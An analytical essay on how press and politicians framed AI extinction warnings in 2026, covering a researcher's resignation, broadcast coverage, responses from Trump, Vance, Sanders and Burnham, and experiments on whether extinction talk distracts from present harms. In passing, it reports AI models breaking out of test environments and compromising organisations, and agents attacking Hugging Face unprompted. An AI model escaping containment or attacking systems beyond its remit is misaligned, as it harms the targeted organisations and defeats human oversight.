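Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out the danger at length in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking often repeated the warning in public. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the risks. The same year, technology executives and researchers signed a 22-word statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", and in June TIME printed "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted. By contrast, John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told the Columbia Journalism Review that his magazine ran a short piece reporting the statement and noting that opinions differed. The alarm later faded, and when Weiss-Blatt wrote her essay, she thought people had started to see AI more as an opportunity than as a threat.

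### From one resignation to the evening news

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

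Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported both posts within hours in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, for the technology site The Next Web.

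Coxon's post had 70 million views when PBS discussed it the next day, in a broadcast carried by the Minnesota station TPT. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that by the evening of 10 September the post had 159 million views and Hubinger's reply had 41 million. Three days later the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put Coxon's total at 169 million, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. X counts a view when it displays a post to someone, so the number of people who read Coxon's post carefully will be far lower.

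Better-known figures also commented. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" that people would soon lose control of AI for good, with catastrophic results. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported his warning that "most people could die". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, though paddo pointed out that Amodei also published a plan to keep building.

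The Pentagon had rejected the warning by 10 September, so journalists could also report a dispute. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, set out who was on each side. On 14 September NBC's *Today* opened with the words "Doomsday warning!" On 19 September *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, from the public radio programme *On the Media*, examined what it called a "feverish debate".

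ABC's *World News Tonight* opened on 15 September with President Trump's dismissal of the warnings. The anchor, David Muir, attributed the estimate of more than 10 percent to "a former AI researcher". The estimate was in fact from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. Muir had apparently confused him with Coxon. Viewers therefore did not learn that the number came from someone responsible for making the company's AI safe, which was the most surprising thing about it.

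### Why this warning spread

Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, he guessed that an AI which thinks it can kill us "just murders us". Another safety researcher had left Anthropic in February 2026 to study poetry, distressed by the pace of progress, but the departure drew only a little attention.

Casey Newton, a technology journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, at first thought little of Coxon's post for this reason. He later came to believe that the public had become more willing to listen. By September Anthropic was worth $965 billion and was about to sell shares to the public. Its models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Public opinion was also turning against AI. Newton also gives weight to Hubinger's reply, because employees rarely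 endorse a public attack on their own company.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He argues that the Hugging Face attack and breakthroughs such as OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had since dried the ground out. Fear then spread, he says, because it makes the simplest story and people find it hard to ignore.

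Lambert also describes some ordinary publicity work by Coxon, who had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before posting and who, Lambert suspects, asked AI safety groups to help spread the post. On the same day, Joe Rogan's podcast featured Daniel Kokotajlo, another prominent voice on AI risk. Lambert calls the campaign opportunistic, however well-run it looked, mainly because nobody involved seems to have expected the post to spread so widely.

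In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball allows that the post may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about AI. But he thinks the industry had "groomed" the public for years to respond with awe, by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and encouraging the belief that brilliant men were creating things the rest of us couldn't understand.

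Comparing Coxon's post with two other warnings helps to test these explanations. The February resignation came from the same company and had a similar motive, but it was a minor story, while Coxon's was a sensation. Any grooming of the public had mostly happened by February, so it can't explain the difference. Events in the months between explain it better, and Newton and Lambert both mention one of them, the Hugging Face attack.

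But those events can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a similar warning just before Coxon did. The public had already heard about the same incidents, yet his post didn't make extinction the main topic of the week's news. Coxon wrote more bluntly, had given up a job and soon had a senior colleague's support. He may also have been lucky. People share what others are already sharing, so the story might have been much smaller if the first hour had gone slightly differently.

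Ball's explanation is more convincing about what happened next. It may explain why so many interviewers reacted with shock instead of asking how anyone had arrived at 10 percent, but it doesn't explain why the story broke in September.

### Too alarmed, or too trusting?

Critics on the right accused the broadcasters of panic. *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a regular Fox News column on the rival networks, complained that they offered "forecasts, not facts". It quoted the *Today* presenter Savannah Guthrie asking Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic how worried people should be, and his reply, "Extremely worried."

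That is a fair criticism of an opening like "Doomsday warning!", which frightens viewers before it tells them anything. It is less fair to Tyrangiel, who went on to describe the attack on Hugging Face, arguably the most important fact in the story. The charge is also slightly odd when made against the rival networks, because right-leaning outlets gave existential risk more space than left-leaning ones did until 2024, and Coxon himself later appeared on Fox.

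Andrew Sharp, who writes about technology and sport, accepts in *Some of All Fears* (2026) that anxiety about AI is rational, but he calls the coverage absurd and irresponsible because the people giving the warnings have been wrong before. In 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a primitive ancestor of ChatGPT, was too dangerous to release. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs. Sharp also lists obstacles missing from the frightening scenarios. Launching a nuclear weapon usually takes several people, and most large companies keep backups of their data disconnected from the internet.

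Viewers should have heard about these obstacles. The past warnings are weaker evidence. GPT-2 does look like a false alarm, but a prediction made in 2025 about what might happen "soon" has hardly had time to be proved wrong. Past false alarms are a reason to check the next warning carefully, and some warnings can be checked. On 12 September Amodei said he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet. By September 2027 it should be much clearer whether he was right.

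Other critics thought reporters were too trusting. Ball was dismayed that they seldom asked where the claims came from, and thought most had assumed that the technology's makers must know best. He quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), Bender had similarly urged humanities scholars to "resist hierarchies of knowledge".

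In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) complained that the New York Times had presented Coxon as a whistleblower whose rebellion would "change everything", although Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and offered "zero evidence". Bode is right that a resignation is not evidence about what AI will do. But he misstates the warning when he says the press told people that software had become as aware as a human. Coxon was writing about superintelligence, which doesn't need to be conscious. Bode also argues that the warnings help the industry, but a claim can be useful to a company and still be true.

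Constantin reported the Pentagon's objections and ABC led with the president's, so it would be too strong to say that reporters treated AI's builders as the only experts. But when scientists give the warning and politicians and officials reject it, the dispute looks like science against politics. The Fox column, which was mocking the coverage, described the dispute as Trump "versus the big brains". Lambert is also an AI researcher, and he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. Viewers who saw only the politicians' objections would not have known that specialists disagree among themselves.

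Ball relies on examples and doesn't count whom reporters quoted. Repeating the 2018 British study on the September 2026 coverage would show how far he is right.

### What a good report would include

Fox accused the networks of passing on a frightening forecast without testing it, and Ball accused reporters of doing the same with the industry's forecast. Adding a calmer voice to the coverage would satisfy Fox but not Ball. Reporters could satisfy Ball by no longer quoting the people who build AI, but they would lose the sources who know most about the systems.

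A better answer divides up the question. Someone who trains language models for three years learns a lot about how fast the models improve and how poorly anyone understands them, but very little about viruses or missile bases. Hubinger's estimate depends on all of these, so no single interview can test it.

| Question | Who could help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What have AI systems already done? | Independent investigators and the organisations attacked |
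| How fast are the systems improving? | Company researchers and outside testers |
| Could an AI kill very large numbers of people? | Biologists, weapons specialists and people who run power grids |
| Could people stop it in time? | Security engineers and the operators of data centres |
| What should governments or companies do? | Experts in law and regulation, and people who would bear the costs |

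Reporters neglected the last question in particular. Forlini (2026), in Fortune two days after Coxon's post, complained that he never said what people were supposed to do. Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers". In Entman's terms, the story had a problem and a cause but often no remedy, which may frighten people without helping them decide anything.

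A news report should also explain what Hubinger's 10 percent means. Lambert complains that people use "existential risk" for very different outcomes, and credits Hubinger with writing plainly that AI could "kill all humans". Christiano was talking about an irreversible loss of control in which most people could die, so his warning doesn't confirm Hubinger's number. Hubinger offered his figure as a personal opinion, and it can't be checked against past cases the way a forecaster's chance of rain can be checked against the weather, because nobody has observed what happens to civilisations that build superintelligence.

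Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the speaker's work. She complains that they rarely mention the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who have funded many of the organisations concerned with AI risk. Reporters should ask the same questions about sceptics, including the Pentagon, which wants to use AI in war. Knowing who funds a speaker can help an audience decide how carefully to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false.

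All this may sound like too much for a short television item. But a report on Hubinger's estimate could have gone like this:

> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. That is his personal judgement, and his company is about to sell shares to the public. Other AI researchers think extinction is far less likely, but some worry about biological weapons and attacks on power grids. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to. That company locked them out within days, and killing everyone would take far greater abilities than those agents showed. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Three leading AI companies say it is time to slow down, but the president disagrees.

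A newsreader could get through that in under a minute.

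## How politicians use the framing

Much of the news coverage in September 2026 described a problem and a cause but no remedy. Politicians rarely leave out the remedy, because it is usually what they want people to support. Sorting four of their responses by Entman's functions shows how much they differ.

| | Donald Trump, September | JD Vance | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Andy Burnham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
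| **Problem** | A conspiracy against AI and data centres | Companies that build something dangerous, then turn to the government | Companies losing control of AI that could kill people | AI that improves itself without human direction |
| **Cause** | Democrats and other opponents of AI | Developers who avoid responsibility | Technology executives who write their own rules | Progress faster than anyone expected |
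| **Judgement** | Treasonous | Irresponsible | Irresponsible | Dangerous, and a matter for elected governments |
| **Remedy** | A strong president and no slowdown | Stop, or hand out the tools for defence | A ban, a pause and a new federal department | An international agreement on human control |

Vance and Sanders both blame the companies, and then recommend nearly opposite things.

### "Hoax"

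On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, President Trump posted that the danger of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. In one post, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he described the fear as robots "marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all". This is the Terminator framing, but Amodei had warned about a swarm of AI agents, which would not need robots.

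Calling a warning a hoax is a stronger charge than calling it a mistake, because it implies that someone is knowingly spreading a false story. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic about AI and grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Anyone who already believes those were hoaxes can then dismiss the AI warnings without hearing them.

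Trump also argued that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). This is a point about the harm of slowing down, which would matter even if the danger were real. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. But people who ask for rules that could ruin them are, if anything, more likely to be sincere. The question supports Trump's position only if the companies expect the rules to hurt somebody else more. He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, so he evidently thought an AI company could do things a government ought to prevent.

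His tone softened later. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks after that, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". These remarks are hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax, because they accept that AI carries some risk, but his policy had changed much less than his description of the problem.

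### Frankenstein, for and against regulation

Vice President Vance acknowledged from the start that AI had risks. On the day of the hoax posts, he told reporters that it felt "a little bit weird" for AI companies to beg for regulation, and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain.

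He was kinder about Amodei's motives on the *All-In* podcast, saying people had told him that Amodei was earnest and not pursuing regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to protect established companies from competitors. In Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), he objects instead to developers who announce that they have built Frankenstein and then propose "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. If it was too late for that, they should give other companies the means to fight back. He said businesses were desperate for protection against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models and could not get it.

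People who bring up Frankenstein usually want precaution. Vance instead used the story to argue that the maker is responsible, which is a fair reading of Mary Shelley. Late in the novel, Victor Frankenstein asks a magistrate for help. The magistrate promises to try, but warns that catching the creature will probably prove impossible.

Vance's argument is weak on the word "stop", because if one company stops alone, rivals who may be less careful can carry on. His answer does not solve that problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the industry would need the government's help with international coordination.

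Others drew the opposite conclusion from the Frankenstein comparison, that the government should step in when AI's makers are alarmed. Hale (2026), in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, covered American lawmakers who wanted guardrails in place before the midterm elections. CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) put Vance's remark in a headline about AI behaving in unexpected ways, with the words "JD Vance Warns of 'Frankenstein'". A reader who saw only the headline would probably think he supported regulation.

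At the end of September, Vance rejected the Terminator scenario. In IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, he said that Americans who think of AI imagine Skynet taking over the nuclear weapons and robots killing people, and "that's just not gonna happen". He saw danger in careless companies and, above all, in AI that helps hackers. He proposed relying on competition and existing product liability law, which lets people sue over products that harm them, with more regulation if these failed.

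Product liability works fairly well for hacking, because victims can sue and the next company then takes more care. It is useless against extinction, because no victims would be left to sue and no companies would be left to take more care. Competition may even increase the risk of extinction, since companies cite it as their reason for not slowing down. Vance's policy is therefore sensible if he is right about Skynet, but IANS reports no support for his view beyond his own assurance.

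Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) reports that by 2 October Vance had also likened the excitement about AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to the official response to the pandemic. In this comparison the danger comes from governments that overreact, rather than from the companies, as it did in his Frankenstein comparison.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

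Senator Sanders and Representative Casar published their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders told Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Sanders and Casar combine warnings of extinction with an attack on big business. The headline of Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a warning that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", and a line below it refers to "a handful of Big Tech CEOs". Casar had complained that advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that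 earlier in the year he had urged Democrats to become "AI populists" on the side of working people. This framing is convenient for politicians who were already campaigning against tech executives, because they can blame the same people for lost jobs and for the end of the world.

The definition of superintelligence is the most important part of the bill, and it is much broader than the speeches suggest. Cappelletti describes the banned technology as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. But the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any that someone could easily modify to do so. A program about as good as a person at many kinds of office work might therefore be illegal, even though it would fall well short of superintelligence in the usual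 sense. Some of today's models might also qualify, depending on how officials read "a broad range".

The summary's second test is whether a system could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which is close to the extinction argument's premise of decisive power. The new department would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could easily delete a program that merely matched office workers, but a system capable of disempowering humanity might be able to prevent this.

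Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The summary calls the prison term "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", which is only roughly true. American law sets a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, but a 25-year minimum for developing an atomic weapon without authority.

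Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Milder measures also have support. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley responded to an actual incident, opening an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and, Newton reports, calling OpenAI's handling of it "reckless".

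### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November British Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. The statement published that day, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not mention robots or extinction. The main danger it describes is AI that builds better versions of itself with little or no human involvement, which Burnham called "a dangerous tipping point". He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

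Under the compact's four guardrails, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check developers' work, and the public could be confident that AI was serving good purposes. Burnham did not propose a ban or a pause.

Burnham's first guardrail begins with the words "AI does what we want". The day before, the leaders of the government's AI Security Institute had written to him about the risks. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their letter as saying that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Taken strictly, the guardrail requires something that his own advisers think nobody can yet do. A government that meant it literally would have to stop companies from building more capable systems until somebody found a method, though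 it could sign the compact and change very little if it meant the guardrail only as an aspiration.

"Humans must remain in control" also leaves open which humans. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI would satisfy the principle. Burnham partly dealt with this by saying elected governments should shape AI's future, but the G20 includes unelected governments.

The vagueness is probably deliberate, or at least useful. It lets countries that disagree about extinction, and people who worry mainly about hacking, agree on the need for control. Many of them would not have supported a slogan about killer robots.

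### What the nuclear comparison brings with it

The comparison with nuclear weapons appeals to people well beyond the left. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, a column on a conservative site, Maness (2026) argues for applying the lessons of nuclear policy to AI and keeping humans accountable. A day later, another right-leaning site published Moratto's (2026) opposing article, *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*.

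An analogy can make some policies look natural before anyone has argued for them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI Is Like…*, and warned lawmakers against using them without reflection. The nuclear analogy suggests that a few powerful actors hold the technology, that inspectors can watch them, and that even enemies can sign treaties about it.

Nuclear inspection works largely because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, specialised plants that are hard to hide. Inspectors can also measure the material and notice if some of it is missing. Training the most capable AI models is somewhat similar, because it takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, and only a few companies can afford it. Export controls, which Sanders and Casar want to use, depend on that similarity.

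The similarity to nuclear weapons mostly ends once a model is trained. A finished model is a file, so it can be copied without removing the original, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the stores. Some companies also publish their models for anyone to download. A treaty that counted models like warheads would therefore fail, and controls would have to apply to the chips, the data centres and the training.

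Civilian use is a harder problem for AI than for nuclear technology. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons generally need about 90 percent, and an inspector can measure the difference. No such measurement separates an AI that finds a software flaw to repair it from one that finds the flaw to break in. Vance's demand that companies share their tools for defence is reasonable for AI, though it would be mad for warheads.

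A nuclear weapon threatens the country it is aimed at, so each side has a reason to want its own, but a misaligned superintelligence would also threaten the country that built it. When Trump describes a race that America must win against China, he assumes that the winner would control the result. If both governments doubted this, they might reach an agreement more easily than the nuclear powers did, because neither would be giving up anything it could use. But they would have to be persuaded of the danger by argument, without a demonstration like Hiroshima.

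### "Doomer", "science fiction" and "denier"

In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) defines AI doomers as people who argue that AI poses a high risk of extinction. Used that way, the word is a handy if unflattering description. But it covers both Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants companies to stop building AI, so it hides their disagreement about what to do.

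David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, uses "doomer" as an accusation when he speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu reports that Sacks and his fellow podcasters also suggested that the September alarm was a "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the elections. Elon Musk used nearly the same word in a reply to Parker Thayer, a researcher who had found that doomers' accounts spread Jacob Coxon's resignation post in its first minutes, and that donors who had invested in Anthropic also funded some of these people. A reporter can check these claims, but they concern the campaign rather than the danger. Within days, Musk himself was calling for more government oversight of AI.

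By contrast, calling the warnings "science fiction" suggests that the danger is unreal because it resembles a story, as Vance did with Skynet. It makes no claim about motives. But many real things appeared in fiction first, including the robot vacuum cleaner. The comparison would count against the warnings only if someone showed that they depend on something that exists only in the film, such as machines that hate us.

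A writer can use a label and still give reasons that readers can judge separately from it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) complains of "AI doomsaying" but also gives two arguments. He thinks that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value us, and that people could fight a hostile AI with other AIs. The first argument rests on the assumption that Bostrom invented the paperclip maximiser to attack. The second is better because it challenges the premise that a hostile AI would have decisive power, but it requires the other AIs to stay on our side.

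People who worry about AI also label their opponents. One label is "accelerationist", which some of those opponents chose for themselves and which Basu applies to Trump. "Denier" is more hostile. It comes from the argument over climate change, where the evidence is much stronger, and so implies a scientific consensus that doesn't exist on AI risk. Trump draws on the same argument to dismiss concern about AI when he groups AI with what he calls the global warming scam. Newton uses a similar label, "oligarch-friendly administration", which describes whose side the government is on but not whether AI is dangerous.

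### Did the images change any policy?

The speeches and the bill are on record, but it is much harder to establish whether Frankenstein or Skynet led anyone to a policy. The order of events is evidence against some of the obvious explanations.

Sanders and Casar announced their plan by 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. The surge of extinction warnings therefore can't have prompted the bill, though it may have won the bill supporters. Dahlkamp and Brugger attributed the plan to a string of cyberattacks using AI. Thayer instead suspected, because the events were so close together, that Coxon had spoken out to help the bill, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that.

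Trump opposed AI regulation long before he called the risk a hoax. He revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, so the word "hoax" probably justified a policy he already had. Basu thinks Trump sees the AI boom as part of his legacy. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, reads the vice president's half-sceptical manner as a model for Republicans after Trump. Both may be right, but they are guessing about motives.

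Burnham attributed his change of emphasis to briefings, though a politician's account of his own motives isn't proof. In September he was already telling Parliament that AI posed risks to national security. By 30 November he had talked to the AI Security Institute, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he said those conversations suggested that self-improving AI could be close. His officials published the institute's letter so that others could read what he had been told. His government was also dealing with an attack on its benefits department that it suspected AI had helped to carry out.

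## The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Some critics of extinction talk worry mainly that it leaves no time for other policies. They argue that ministers, editors and donors neglect people whom AI is already harming while they think about superintelligence. This argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because a sincere warning could have the same effect.

### Harms that already have victims

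The claim became well known in spring 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any AI more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They listed the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse. They wanted a say for migrants facing automated border checks, gig workers, and the people who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what chatbots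 produce. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four listed authors, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Six weeks later, after Geoffrey Hinton left Google, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) argued similarly in *No need to wait for the future* that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers". They gave the example of a recruitment program that favours men for computing jobs because it has learned that most computer experts are men. They also pointed to the water used to cool data centres, an estimated 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized one.

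The surge of warnings in September 2026 revived the argument. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026), who writes for The Intercept, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that everybody knows about. She didn't try to establish what the executives really believed, but she found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and support for banning AI in classrooms were both growing across party lines when the warnings came. Ten days later, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argued that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to see the havoc AI is causing.

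The claim is most convincing as a point about power. The people AI harms today, such as those the police arrest because of a faulty face match, often have little money and few contacts in the press, so they are the first to lose attention when a more dramatic story comes along. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, suggests that if extinction is a real possibility, every other problem looks small beside it. Hopes for superintelligence can have the same effect. If a friendly superintelligence will soon deliver fusion power, there seems little point in worrying about how much electricity data centres use now.

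### What has to be true

The argument needs four premises:

1. Scarcity: attention is limited.
2. Capture: extinction talk takes a share of it.
3. Displacement: present harms would otherwise have had that share.
4. Action: with less attention, people do less about present harms.

Hardly anyone would dispute that attention is scarce, and after September 2026 it would be hard to dispute that extinction talk captures it. It is much less obvious that extinction talk displaces coverage of present harms. When *World News Tonight* opened with President Trump's dismissal of the warnings, the story it displaced may well have been about a storm or a murder trial. Extinction talk might even increase attention to present harms, if people who come to AI through a frightening headline go on to read about deepfakes. The premise that attention leads to action is plausible but rough, since officials sometimes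 get more done on subjects that are out of the news.

Critics also apply the claim to three different kinds of attention. Some mean public concern, so that a person who hears about extinction worries less about bias. Others mean news coverage. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggests that debates about distant disaster tempt outlets looking for clicks, and says she is most concerned about "what's not being said". Others mean money and lawmaking. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* argues that effective regulation needs research into harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. The claim could be true of one kind of attention and false of the others. For example, voters could stay just as worried about deepfakes while their parliament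 spent the whole year on superintelligence.

### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern in three experiments between February and June 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the results. The 10,800 participants came from a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and none took part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

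Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

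Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The first experiment asked about capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause the problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up two things, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment asked all three questions.

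The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of present harms. The table shows their estimated effects on those ratings. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

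| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

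Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly not due to chance. So, if anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could also do ordinary damage.

The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is the largest change in the table and only just misses statistical significance at the conventional 0.05 level. The third experiment did not replicate it, although it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, rather than one of each kind as in the second. The published figures imply that any real fall among the third experiment's participants was probably smaller than about 0.2 points out of ten. But those participants were all American, while half of the second experiment's were British, so a larger effect in Britain remains possible.

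In the third experiment, people also rated present harms well above existential risks on both likelihood and AI's capability to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were thinking of literal extinction, since extinction would also eliminate every job.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a person who starts to worry about extinction stops worrying about bias. People don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes words the conclusion more cautiously than the title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

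The experiments have limits even as a test of public concern. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas a real surge of coverage lasts for weeks. They could also rate every risk highly, while voters and editors have to choose between them. Critics such as Jecker fear that extinction stories replace stories about present harms, such as faulty face matches, which people are unlikely to worry about if they never read about them. The experiments didn't test this, because the comparison group read no headlines.

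Experiments of this kind also cannot show what editors, donors or legislators do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes this point. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

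### News, searches and grants

Only about one in 36 of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues studied between 2022 and 2024 mentioned extinction, too few to displace much other news. To test whether the surge in extinction coverage in September 2026 did so, someone would have to count stories about AI's present harms in the weeks before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

The surge in warnings did at least give writers concerned with present harms an occasion to make their case. Lennard and Jacobin both published responses in September, and on 1 October Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", explained on American radio and television why the warnings were overblown. Gebru had just won a Right Livelihood Award, though, so the interview might have happened anyway.

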